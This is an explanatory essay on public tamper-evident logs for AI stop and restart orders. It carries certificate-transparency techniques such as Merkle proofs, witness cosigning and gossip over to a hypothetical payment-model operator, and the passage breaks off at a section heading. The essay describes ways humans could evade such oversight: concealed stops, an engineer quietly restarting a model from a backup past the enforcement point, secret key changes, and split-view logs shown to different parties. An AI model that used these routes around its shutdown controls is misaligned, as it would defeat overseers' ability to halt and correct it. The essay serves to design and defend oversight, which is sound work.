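# Public tamper-evident logs of AI stop and restart commands

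## What would the log record, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The best-known ones hold website certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to recognise a site. These logs are meant to expose wrongly issued certificates. Cloudflare (2025), a network company that runs some of them, put the number of certificates logged since 2013 at over 17 billion.

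A log of AI stop and restart commands would apply the same technique to far fewer records: every signed order to halt or limit an AI system, every signed order that fully or partly lifts a halt, and every change to the keys that can sign such orders. The technique does not depend on what the entries contain. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the later of the two published specifications, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe a general mechanism that could log "any form of binary data", provided someone defines what qualifies for inclusion.

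### One stop, one restart, four abuses

Suppose a company called Arden runs a model that pays suppliers on behalf of several hundred client firms. Three officers hold signing keys, and an order to stop or restart the model needs two of their signatures. On Tuesday the model starts sending payments to the wrong accounts, and two officers sign a stop order. A small program on Arden's servers, the enforcement point, checks both signatures and shuts the model down. On Thursday, after the fault has been repaired, two officers sign a restart order that covers half the clients, and the enforcement point lets the model run for those. A log of these events would have two entries, one for each order.

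Stop authority is the power the three officers hold between them. They can use it to cut several hundred firms off from their payments, or to restart a faulty system that handles those payments. A log is meant to expose four abuses of this power.

- An unjustified stop. The officers cite a safety fault to put pressure on a client with whom Arden is arguing over price.
- A concealed stop. The fault is real, but Arden tells its clients that the outage was maintenance, and nobody outside learns that payments went astray.
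- A quiet restart. On Wednesday night an engineer starts the model again from a backup, with no order at all, while everyone outside believes that it is still off.
- A secret change of keys. Someone replaces an officer's key with their own, or cuts the number of signatures from two to one. Every later order passes the enforcement point's checks, and the officers whose consent the rule required know nothing about it.

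An unjustified stop produces an ordinary log entry, and the difficulty is judging whether the reason was good. A concealed stop or a quiet restart produces no entry, so readers have to detect it by comparing the log with what the model is actually doing. A secret key change can be detected later if Arden logs an order signed with the new key, because any reader can see that no earlier entry introduced that key.

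### What a hash and a signature do

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, the function used in the first version of Certificate Transparency, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a hash that looks unrelated. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint. A client who wrote down the hash of Arden's stop order on Tuesday can check on Friday that the order Arden now produces is the same one, without having kept a copy.

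To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature establishes that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show who had access to the key, when they used it, or whether they had a good reason. Most importantly here, it doesn't show what else they signed. Arden can show a regulator a valid stop order and a valid restart order, and the regulator still can't tell whether there were others.

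### Why an internal log is weak evidence

Arden presumably keeps an audit log already, as most companies do for their important systems. This log is weak evidence because the people who run it can edit it and the people who might object can't see it. Hashes alone don't fix this. Arden could store with each entry the hash of the previous entry, so that any deletion breaks the chain, but an administrator who deletes Wednesday's restart can recompute every later hash and make the shortened log consistent again. Only someone outside Arden who had kept an older hash could show that the log had changed.

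The collapse of DigiNotar in 2011 shows how badly an internal log can fail. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites by signing certificates that state which public key belongs to which domain. Browsers accept signatures from a list of authorities, any of which can certify any website. Cloudflare called this system "a castle with 150 doors". Someone with a false certificate for a site and a way to redirect its traffic can pose as that site and read what visitors send.

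*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar. The intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. It had missed at least one, which covered Google's subdomains. In August someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The public found out at the end of August, after Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it in a forum.

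The intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities, and the log files were generally stored on those same servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering and concluded that the absence of suspicious entries could not show that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates but said the list might not be complete. DigiNotar also had almost no records of when anyone had activated its private keys. A log of key changes is meant to narrow that kind of gap.

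An earlier finding resembles the quiet restart even more closely. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, noted that the serial number of the false Google certificate was not in DigiNotar's own records. DigiNotar ran a service that told browsers whether a certificate was still good, and by default it answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of. A missing record therefore looked the same as a clean one until DigiNotar reversed the default on 1 September.

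Nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the false ones, so people had to stop trusting all of its authorities, including one that the Dutch government used for its own services. *Certificate Transparency*, a later account by Laurie, one of the system's inventors, lists car sales and electronic customs clearance among the things that stopped working in the Netherlands. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. If an intruder took over Arden's servers, the genuine restart orders in its internal log would similarly be as doubtful as the forged ones.

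DigiNotar also failed to report the attack immediately to customers or authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists this failure first among its criticisms. It is comparable to concealing a stop, and better security on the log server would not have prevented it.

### The decision to publish

Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, both at Google, proposed keeping the certificate authorities but making the certificates they issued public. Their stated goal, in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (November 2011), was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain owner's knowledge.

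*Certificate Transparency* (2011), posted a week later on Langley's blog, ImperialViolet, explained why publishing certificates was the right approach. A site may have several valid certificates at once and replaces them regularly, so an outsider who sees an unfamiliar one can't tell an attack from a routine renewal. Only the site can tell, but there was no public record of all the certificates issued for it, so it had no way of seeing a false one.

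Laurie thought each rival proposal had a disqualifying flaw. Sites could tell browsers in advance which certificates to expect, but a site that lost its key would then be unreachable until the instruction expired. Independent "notaries" could scan the web and report which certificates they had seen before, but they would raise an alarm whenever a site renewed its certificate. Notaries, like the schemes that relied on the domain name system, also required users to trust another institution. Laurie argued that a log avoids this because anyone can check the operator's work. In the later specification, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling are more cautious, writing that users must still treat each log as a trusted third party because a dishonest operator could show different versions of it to different people (a split view).

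Publishing certificates in a log doesn't prevent false ones. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the first specification, says that logs only let interested parties detect them. The logs' effectiveness depends on a rule in the same document that browsers should reject any certificate that comes without a log's signed promise to include it. Chrome applied this rule to all newly issued certificates only from April 2018, and Firefox on the desktop only from February 2025. Until a browser enforced the rule, it would still accept a certificate that an authority had left out of the logs.

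If the rule had been in force, victims' browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged. Once it was logged, Google could have found it from about 10 July, some seven weeks before the story broke, but only if someone at Google was reading the log.

### Who does what

A transparency log divides the work among several parties. Carried over to stop orders, the division might look like this.

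| Role | Task | For web certificates | For stop and restart orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Sends entries to the log | Mostly certificate authorities | Arden's key holders, or the enforcement point |
| Log operator | Adds entries and signs statements of the log's contents | Cloudflare and a handful of others | Preferably a body that Arden doesn't control |
| Witness | Countersigns the operator's statements if they fit what it saw before | No such role in the original design | A regulator, a university, another AI company |
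| Monitor | Reads the entries and looks for wrong ones | Site owners, researchers, commercial services | Key holders, clients, regulators, journalists |
| Relying party | Acts only on what the log contains | The browser | The enforcement point |

Two of these roles would have added benefits in a log of AI commands. The certificate specifications let anyone submit a certificate, whether or not they issued it. Under the same rule, a client or departing employee with a copy of a signed stop order could log it against Arden's wishes, making the stop harder to conceal.

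The idea of a witness comes from newer logs. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a worked example by the open-source developer Valsorda, adds witnesses to a public directory of encryption keys whose operator also runs the log. If Arden kept its own log, it would both sign the orders and maintain the list of them, so outside witnesses would be the main check on it.

Monitoring is harder to carry over from web certificates. Laurie and Valsorda both insist that a log is useless if nobody reads it. On the web, monitoring is fairly easy because Google knows which certificates it asked for, and any other certificate for its domains is wrong. An Arden officer can similarly look for orders that bear her signature but that she never signed. But to judge whether Tuesday's stop was justified, a reader would need to know about the misdirected payments, and no signature or hash can provide that information.

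### Where the comparison strains

One of Cloudflare's certificate logs alone received about six million submission requests a day in 2025. A site sends its certificate to every visitor, so publishing the certificate usually reveals little. Laurie worried that a log could grow too large for anyone to watch. Arden might issue three or four stop orders a year, so a log of them would hardly have that problem, but outsiders would learn much more from each entry. Clients, competitors and anyone looking for a weakness to exploit would learn from an entry on Tuesday afternoon that Arden's payment model had a serious fault, possibly two days before Arden had fixed it.

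The other difference concerns refusal, and I think it is the more serious one for the log's central promise.

A browser checks a certificate each time it opens a connection, so an unlogged certificate fails when someone tries to use it. Arden's enforcement point can likewise refuse a restart order that lacks proof of logging. But the engineer on Wednesday night doesn't send a restart order. She uses her administrator rights and a backup to start the model on servers where the enforcement point may not be running. Once a model is running, it may never go through another permission check, in which case a missing log entry would not stop it.

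## How does a transparency log make changes and double versions detectable?

Hashes can protect the record of orders that reached the log, but they can't be used to detect the engineer with the backup. Someone may later alter or delete an entry, or the log operator may show different versions of the log to different people. A structure called a Merkle tree makes changes easy to detect for anyone who has looked at the log before. Double versions are harder to detect, and every known remedy needs several parties to compare what they have seen.

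### Earlier tamper-evident logs

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on the related problem of showing that a document existed on a certain date without having to trust whoever timestamped it. They used hashes to link the timestamps in a chain. Customers held copies of later timestamps, so a forger who backdated one couldn't recompute the rest of the chain without being detected.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1998) designed their scheme against a different opponent, an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log, as happened at DigiNotar. The machine derives a new secret key for each entry from the previous key, which it then erases. An intruder who breaks in finds only the current key and can't rewrite earlier entries without leaving a trace. But checking the log requires the starting key, and anyone who has that key can forge entries, so Arden could give it to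 one trusted auditor but hardly to several hundred clients.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) replaced the chain of hashes with a tree. They estimated that a log might have to send 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is in a chain of 80 million, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. Laurie and colleagues describe Certificate Transparency's tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles logs that don't fill every branch.

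### Building the tree

Suppose Arden's log has grown to seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. Entry 3 is Tuesday's stop order, entry 4 is Thursday's restart order, and the rest are earlier key changes and later orders. The operator first hashes each entry separately, which gives the leaves of the tree, and then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash is left. There are two formulas:

- leaf hash = H(0x00 || entry)
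- node hash = H(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

H is the hash function, || means joining one string to the end of another, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. With the letters that Laurie and colleagues use in their own seven-entry example, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
               /      \
             k          l
           /   \       /  \
          g     h     i    j
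         / \   / \   / \   |
        a   b c   d e   f  |
        |   | |   | |   |  |
entry:  0   1 2   3 4   5  6
```

The letters a to f and j are leaf hashes. Node g is H(0x01 || a || b), node k is H(0x01 || g || h), and the root is H(0x01 || k || l). A fixed rule determines the tree's shape. For n entries, the operator takes the largest power of two smaller than n, puts that many entries on the left and the rest on the right, then splits each side the same way. With seven entries, four go left and three go right, and the three split into a pair and a single entry. Two people with the same list therefore always compute the same root.

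The operator signs the root together with the number 7, and this signed statement is the tree head. If anyone later changes a comma in entry 3, d changes, and so do h, k and the root.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, this seven-entry list would have the same root as a four-entry list made up of the joined hashes a || b, c || d and e || f, followed by entry 6. Hashing the "entry" a || b would give g, and the rest of the tree would match in the same way. The operator could sign the same root with two different lengths and produce either list on request. The four-entry list would be mostly gibberish, and no enforcement point would obey it, but the root would no longer commit the operator to one list. With the prefixes, a || b hashes to a different value as an entry than as a pair of hashes.

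### Proving that an entry is in the log

One of Arden's clients has a copy of Tuesday's stop order and the tree head for length 7. To show that the order is in the log, the operator sends three hashes, [c, g, l]. These hashes are the inclusion proof for entry 3, and the client's software checks the proof in four steps.

1. It hashes its own copy of the order and gets d.
2. It computes H(0x01 || c || d) and gets h.
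3. It computes H(0x01 || g || h) and gets k.
4. It computes H(0x01 || k || l) and compares the result with the root in the tree head.

The software uses the entry's number and the log's length to determine on which side each hash belongs, so a successful check also establishes the order's position in the log. If Arden had sent the client an altered copy, d and every hash above it would be different. To make the altered copy pass, Arden would need substitute hashes that still led to the signed root, which would require finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

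The proof contains at most one hash per level of the tree, so the number of hashes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up. Each hash takes 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 |
| 144,660,325 | 28 | 896 |

The last row is the final size of a certificate log that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, ran for the second half of 2025.

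Arden's own log would hardly need short proofs. At eight orders a year, it would take 125 years to reach a thousand entries, so any reader could download the whole list and recompute the root. Short proofs would still help the enforcement point, which could check a restart order, its proof and a tree head without connecting to the log. They would matter more if hundreds of AI companies shared one log.

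### Proving that nothing earlier has changed

A journalist saved the log's tree head when the log had four entries. The root was k, the hash covering entries 0 to 3. A few months later the log has seven entries, and she wants to check whether the first four have changed. The consistency proof from length 4 to length 7 is a single hash, l. Her software computes H(0x01 || k || l) with her saved k and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the new tree contains her old one unchanged as its left subtree.

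The calculation is this short because four is a power of two. Had she saved the tree head one entry earlier, at length 3, the old root would have been H(0x01 || g || c). That value doesn't appear in the seven-entry tree because c is now paired with d. The proof in this case is [c, d, g, l]. Her software first hashes g and c together to rebuild the old root and checks it against the one she saved. It then combines the same g and c with d and l to compute the new root. Since both calculations use g and c, the first three entries must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues say such a proof needs at most one hash more than the rounded-up base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, or 21 hashes for a million entries.

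Suppose Arden persuades the operator to delete Tuesday's stop order and close the gap. The restart order moves up to position 3, so the left half of the tree no longer hashes to k. The operator would need a hash that combines with k to produce the new root, and has no practical way to find one, so the journalist doesn't get a valid consistency proof when she asks for it.

A client who first looks at the log after the deletion will not notice it. As with a simple hash chain, someone must have kept an older value to detect the change. Here that value is a tree head, which is easy to keep because it is only a few lines long.

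The same property stops an honest operator from repairing a mistake. In September 2025 IPng Networks, a network company that runs certificate logs, had to retire and replace one of them after a software bug put incorrect data into its tree at two positions, both more than four million entries in. If Arden's log were replaced this way, no consistency proof would connect the new log to the old one, so a dishonest operator could falsely claim a bug to discard records it wanted to hide. Copying the old log's last tree head into the new log as its first entry would at least commit the operator to the old log's contents.

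### What the proofs leave open

Neither proof shows that an entry is true, because a false reason for Tuesday's stop gets a leaf hash just as a true one would. The proofs also don't show that Arden entered every event. The log assigns numbers only to the entries it receives, so a restart that nobody submitted leaves no gap between entries 3 and 4.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is still current. Valsorda lists this as an open limitation of the keyserver he built, where a proof shows that a user's encryption key is in the log, but a newer key for the same user may appear later in the log. This could be dangerous for stop orders. If Arden stops the model again on Friday, Thursday's restart order still has a valid proof, so an enforcement point that checked only the proof would accept the order a second time. Valsorda expects tools that can efficiently prove "this is the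 latest entry" to be ready for production before the end of 2026. In a log as small as Arden's, the enforcement point could read to the end to check for a later order.

### Two valid logs

Some months later the model is off after another fault. Two officers want to restart it without the regulator's knowledge, and the log operator helps them by preparing two versions of the next entry. Entry 7 is a restart order in version A and a routine key replacement in version B. The enforcement point receives the restart order with an inclusion proof and a signed tree head from version A. The order passes its checks, so it starts the model. The regulator and the clients download version B, recompute its root, check it against the tree head they saved last month, and find nothing wrong either.

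This is a split view. None of the checks described so far can detect it, because they only compare a log with its own past, and each version passes that comparison.

The operator takes on a lasting risk. No consistency proof can ever connect the two versions again, so the operator has to maintain both permanently and keep each audience from ever seeing a tree head meant for the other.

A split view can also happen without the operator's knowledge. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that someone who steals the log's signing key can show a false version to a chosen victim while everyone else still sees the genuine log. They estimated that an attacker would need to steal or coerce signatures from one certificate authority and two logs to target a web user this way.

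Browsers haven't closed this gap. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) examined the major browsers' documentation, tested their behavior, and found that none checks inclusion proofs itself. Each browser trusts seven or eight logs and accepts a certificate if it carries signed promises from two of them. An attacker who controls any two of these logs can use those two, so users rely on all but one of the logs being honest.

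### Gossip

Readers of the log can expose a split view by comparing tree heads, a practice engineers call gossip. If the enforcement point and the regulator hold signed tree heads for length 8 with different roots, the two heads together prove that the operator signed two versions of the log. If the lengths differ, either side can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce if the two versions conflict.

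In 2015, Laurent Chuat and colleagues published what they believed were the first gossip protocols for certificate logs. In their design, browsers pass tree heads to the websites they visit during ordinary connections, and the websites pass them on to other visitors. The idea has remained largely academic. Treitz explains that browsers have no standard way to communicate directly with each other and that home routers and firewalls make users hard to reach. One method of relaying the messages through web servers was implemented but is now deprecated.

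Treitz also used Tamarin, a program that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol, to examine what gossip could prove if it did work. In the model, users send their tree heads to an honest monitor. The monitor can then show that the operator kept two versions, but it can't tell whether a certificate authority was involved, because a tree head doesn't contain the authority's signature. A malicious log could even raise a false alarm about a good certificate. Similarly, a regulator who obtained version A's tree head would know that the operator had lied, but would need the restart order itself to find out which officers had signed it.

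Chrome does pass on this kind of evidence for users who opt in. It sends Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter, along with the logs' promises, and Google checks whether the logs kept those promises. Treitz gives the chance of catching an attacker as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a browser submits a given certificate and n is the number of times the attacker shows a false one to participating users. If p were 1%, an attacker who did this 300 times would have a 95% chance of being caught.

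Random sampling can detect mass surveillance of the kind that followed the DigiNotar break-in. But Arden may have only one enforcement point that receives only one improper restart order. With n = 1 and the same p, the chance of detecting that order is 1%, so the enforcement point would have to send every order it receives to a monitor.

Arden's enforcement point might not be able to compare its view of the log with anyone else's. Syta and colleagues object that gossip detects an attack only afterwards, and that an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block the messages indefinitely. The enforcement point runs on Arden's servers, so if Arden is the party hiding something, it also controls the only connection the enforcement point could use for that comparison.

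A newer proposal, *Fortress* (2026), would replace separate gossip channels with contacts that people already have, such as those in a messaging app or those between software publishers and their users. Arden's clients could do something similar by adding the latest tree head to the invoices they send each other. This might well catch an operator who showed different logs to different clients, but the enforcement point would still be as isolated as before.

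### Collecting signatures in advance

Syta and colleagues proposed doing the comparison before anyone relies on a tree head. The operator sends each new tree head to a group of witnesses, who check that it extends the last one they signed and then sign it. Arden's enforcement point has a built-in list of the witnesses' public keys and refuses any restart order whose inclusion proof doesn't lead to a tree head with enough of their signatures. The enforcement point can check this without a network connection, so Arden gains nothing by disconnecting it.

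An operator must now get the witnesses to sign version A before the enforcement point will accept it. To do so, the operator must either control enough witnesses or show version A to honest ones, who will then refuse to sign version B.

Syta and colleagues designed their 2015 protocol, CoSi, for thousands of witnesses, such as all the companies that run top-level internet domains. Collecting signatures one at a time becomes impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, so CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree and merges their signatures on the way up. The result typically takes less than 100 bytes. In a test on 32 machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds on each round trip between witnesses, 8,192 simulated witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

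They also noted that signatures on the tree heads wouldn't have helped browsers of the time. Those browsers checked the logs' promises but not the tree heads. Arden's witnesses would be equally useless if the programmers of its enforcement point left out the check for their signatures.

Arden would need only ten or so witnesses, not thousands, so the operator could collect an ordinary, separate signature from each, as in current protocols.

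### What a witness checks

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* is an open specification from C2SP, a community project that writes such specifications for cryptographic software. Each witness serves a list of logs and needs to store only the latest tree head it has signed for each one.

1. The log operator sends the new tree head, the length of the last one this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
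2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated length with its own record.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the length hasn't changed, the two roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new tree head, and only then returns its own signature with the current time.

Under the protocol, a witness compares the new record with the old one and saves it in a single step that no other request may interrupt. Otherwise, a witness handling two requests at once could accidentally endorse a split view by signing a long log, overwriting its record with one of a shorter log, and later signing a different continuation of the shorter log.

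A witness doesn't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a blog post for developers of such logs, explains that judging entries takes knowledge of a particular field and is the monitors' job, while one witness can serve almost any log. A university could run a witness for Arden's log without anyone there knowing what a stop order was.

Witness signatures alone don't guarantee that monitors see new entries in time. A design note from Sigsum (2021), an open-source project that builds witness signing into its logs, describes the problem. The operator can keep showing the regulator an old tree head while it adds a harmful entry and has the witnesses sign the longer log. The enforcement point accepts the entry, and the regulator sees it much later or never. Only one version of the log exists, so nobody can prove afterwards that the operator or a witness did anything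 wrong.

Sigsum suggested fixing this by adding a time that the witnesses verify, and the witness protocol now requires every witness to date its signature. A reader can then reject a tree head that is too old. This needs care in a log like Arden's, where months may pass without a new entry and an old tree head may still be genuine. Valsorda's keyserver publishes a newly signed tree head once a day even if nothing has changed. Under the same rule, Arden's regulator would know something was wrong if the latest signatures were two days old.

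The specification's section on how monitors obtain witnessed tree heads is still a placeholder. According to that section, monitors may need more signatures than other users, and the mechanism is under discussion.

### How many signatures are enough?

Call the number of witnesses n, the number of signatures required t, and the number of dishonest witnesses f. Suppose the operator has collected t signatures for version A and another t for version B. That makes 2t signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2t − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs both, because neither version extends the other. Everyone who signed twice must therefore be dishonest, and there are only f dishonest witnesses. The operator can't obtain both sets of signatures if

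2t − n > f.

With ten witnesses (n), seven required signatures (t) and three dishonest witnesses, 2t − n is 4, which is more than 3, so a split view fails. The three dishonest witnesses sign both versions, but each version still needs four honest signatures. That would take eight honest witnesses, and there are only seven. If the enforcement point required six signatures, each version would need only three honest ones, and the split view would succeed.

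A higher threshold makes the log easier to halt.

| Signatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Unavailable witnesses that halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

With a threshold of seven, the log stops when four witnesses are unavailable. The operator can still receive orders but can't produce a tree head that the enforcement point will accept, so a model that needs a logged restart order stays off. A dishonest witness can also withhold its signature on purpose, which looks much like a technical fault. For example, a rival AI company serving as a witness might do this to keep Arden's model off a little longer. Seven out of ten is a sensible threshold because if all three dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the seven honest ones are just enough. It fits a general rule, which Syta and colleagues cite, that a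 system needs 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f arbitrary failures.

The enforcement point and the monitors can use different thresholds. If the enforcement point requires t₁ signatures and the monitors require t₂, then by the same argument, the condition becomes t₁ + t₂ − n > f. Arden could let the enforcement point accept five signatures, so that an outage of five witnesses wouldn't delay a restart, and ask the monitors to require nine. Five plus nine minus ten is four, which is again more than three. But the monitors couldn't get nine signatures whenever two or more witnesses were down, and would have to decide each time whether the cause was an outage or an attack.

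Valsorda's keyserver accepts a tree head with signatures from two of three witnesses. For n = 3 and t = 2, 2t − n is 1, so this policy tolerates no dishonest witness, although Valsorda writes that users are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. One dishonest witness can sign version A with the second witness and version B with the third. Geomys, the organisation behind the keyserver, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, so in principle it could create a split view while the other two witnesses behaved honestly. This may not matter much for a demonstration service, but a log meant to hold an AI company to account would need a stricter policy, and the log operator shouldn't be one of the witnesses.

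### The witnesses available in 2026

The software is ready to use, and Valsorda measured less than a second of delay from collecting the signatures. The Witness Network project keeps an open list of logs that participating witnesses serve, so a new operator can apply to add its log to the list instead of negotiating with each witness.

Many of these witnesses aren't yet suitable for anything critical. Google runs a development witness, which it warns nobody should rely on "for any reason", and a staging witness, for the last stage of testing before full service. It says its production witness is still in preparation. IPng Networks also offers testing and staging witnesses. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says the system monitors its own uptime but doesn't page anybody when it fails. Valsorda's keyserver used three witnesses, including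 Google's development witness and this one from Geomys.

Google also reserves the right to reset its development witness without notice. A witness that has lost its records will accept any tree head as the first it has seen from a log, including one that contradicts a tree head it signed before the reset. It therefore counts towards f in the formula, even if its owner is honest.

Arden or its regulator could instead contract ten organisations to each keep a witness running and preserve its records. Google invites enquiries about such guaranteed service.

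### Which witnesses count as independent?

The formula is safe only if the estimate of f, the number of dishonest witnesses, is realistic. If one company runs four of ten witnesses, even in different cities, a single management decision or break-in can raise f from 0 to 4. With seven signatures required, 2t − n is also 4, so the formula no longer guarantees protection.

According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric, a team at Google, has given 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses to trusted custodians around the world. In theory, requiring ten signatures out of 15 would tolerate four dishonest devices. The project nevertheless counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because one team is responsible for them. The custodians' locations make it harder to coerce or tamper with all the devices at once. The devices' software is open and has its own public log of updates, so outsiders have a chance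 to spot a malicious update. Even so, a flaw in that software could affect all 15 devices on the same day.

Governments create the same kind of dependence between otherwise unrelated organisations. A regulator, a public university and a private company in one country may have separate staff, software and budgets, but the same court or security agency could order all three to sign a second version and keep it secret. The government might have a reason to do so if Arden's model worked for its defence ministry. To guard against this with ten witnesses and seven required signatures, Arden would have to choose witnesses so that no single government could compel more than three, and no single company, cloud provider or piece of software could bring down more than three at once.

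## What must an entry for a stop, a restart or a key change contain?

Inclusion proofs and witness signatures preserve an entry as Arden submitted it, but they can't supply details that Arden left out. If Thursday's entry contained only the words "restart approved" and two valid signatures, nobody could tell from it which clients had their payments back. Arden could add the details only in a later entry, when it would already know which answer suited it. Before anyone signs the first order, Arden therefore has to decide which fields an entry must contain.

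One way to choose the fields is to list the questions an investigator would ask months later, with access only to the log. Suppose Arden has 400 clients, and its three officers hold keys K1, K3 and K4.

| Question | Field | In Tuesday's stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Which system, and which copies of it? | Scope | The payment model, every copy and any version derived from it, for clients 1 to 400 |
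| What has to happen? | Action | Halt |
| Who ordered it, and under which rule? | Signatures, and the entry that sets the current keys | K1 and K3, under entry 2 |
| When? | Time of signing | 3 March, 14:10 |
| Until when? | End or review date | Until a restart order; review by 10 March |
| On what ground? | Category, and a hash of the evidence | Payments to wrong accounts; hash of the incident file |
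| Which earlier entry does it answer? | Citation | None |

The entry must say which copies of the model the order covers, and this is hard to specify. If Tuesday's order had named two servers, the engineer who started the model from a backup on Wednesday night could argue that the order didn't cover the backup. Arden could identify the model by the hash of its file, which would cover that file wherever it runs. But a minute of further training changes the file and therefore the hash, so the order also has to cover derived versions, and deciding what counts as derived takes judgement.

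The time of signing is the officers' own claim. The witnesses' dated signatures show that the entry was in the log by the dates they give, so a reader can at least see a long delay between the claimed signing time and those dates. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft format for logging what AI agents do, records separately when the agent finished an action, when the recording software captured it and when the log admitted it. The log rejects anything that arrives more than 300 seconds after capture.

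A stop should last until someone lifts it, with a review date so that nobody forgets it. If it expired automatically, the rules would allow the model to restart without a restart order. A restart order should expire if nobody uses it promptly, because the conditions that justified it may change.

Choosing the stated ground from a fixed list of categories lets readers compare and count stops, which is difficult with free text. The hash lets an investigator who later obtains Arden's incident file check whether it has changed since Tuesday. How much of this Arden should publish is a separate question.

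### Why a restart has to name the stop it lifts

If Thursday's entry didn't state its scope, it would be consistent with two conflicting accounts. Arden could tell its regulator that it had cautiously restarted payments for half the clients, and tell its investors that service was back to normal.

A restart entry must cite the stop it lifts as well as state its scope, because stops can overlap. Suppose that on Wednesday Arden's fraud team discovers that someone has targeted 30 clients, ten of them among the first 200, and the officers sign a second stop for those 30. On Thursday, after the original fault is repaired, they sign a restart for clients 1 to 200. If the latest order overrides earlier ones, the AI also restarts for the ten targeted clients, although nobody has dealt with the fraud. If the restart cites Tuesday's stop, it lifts only that stop, and the AI remains stopped for those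 ten.

Two rules are enough to work out what is still stopped:

- remainder of a stop = its scope, minus the scopes of all restarts that cite it
- stopped now = every client in the remainder of at least one stop

In this example, the remainder of Tuesday's stop is clients 201 to 400. The remainder of Wednesday's stop is all 30 clients it targeted, 20 of whom are also in Tuesday's remainder. Together, the two stops leave 210 clients without the model and 190 with it.

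Citations also prevent reuse of an old restart order that still has a valid inclusion proof. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) submitted the same signed decision to resume a halted AI agent 1,000 times within its five-minute validity period. His verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions when it didn't check for duplicates, and only the first when it did. That check depends on a list of records already accepted, which an enforcement point might lose in a crash.

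If each restart order cites the stop it applies to, repeating the order does no harm. Removing clients 1 to 200 from Tuesday's stop a second time changes nothing, and the order doesn't affect later stops because it doesn't cite them. The enforcement point still has to keep a record of which stops apply to it, or read them again from the log.

If a restart order must cite the stop by its hash, two officers can't sign a blank order in advance and leave it for someone else to use, because the hash doesn't exist until the stop does.

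### The seven entries filled in

The seven-entry log from the tree diagram might now look like this. "Key set" gives the entry that established which keys could sign.

| Entry | Date in 2026 | Kind | Content | Signed by | Key set | Lifts | Clients stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 January | First key set | K1, K2 and K3; any two can sign | K1, K2, K3 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 February | Key change | Removes K2 at once | K1, K3 | 0 | – | 0 |
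| 2 | 3 February | Key change | Adds K4 from 10 February | K1, K3, K4 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 3 March | Stop | Payment model, clients 1 to 400 | K1, K3 | 2 | – | 400 |
| 4 | 5 March | Restart | Clients 1 to 200 | K1, K4 | 2 | 3 | 200 |
| 5 | 9 March | Restart | Clients 201 to 400 | K3, K4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 July | Stop | Payment model and the invoice model that feeds it, clients 1 to 400 | K1, K3 | 2 | – | 400 |

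Neither restart has a "partial" or "full" label. Readers can tell which it is from the last column, so Arden can't call entry 4 a full restart without contradicting the entry's scope. Entry 6 is a wider stop than entry 3 because it covers a second model. The secret restart in the split view would be entry 7 and would have to cite entry 6. If it listed only the payment model, the invoice model would stay off.

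### What a program can check

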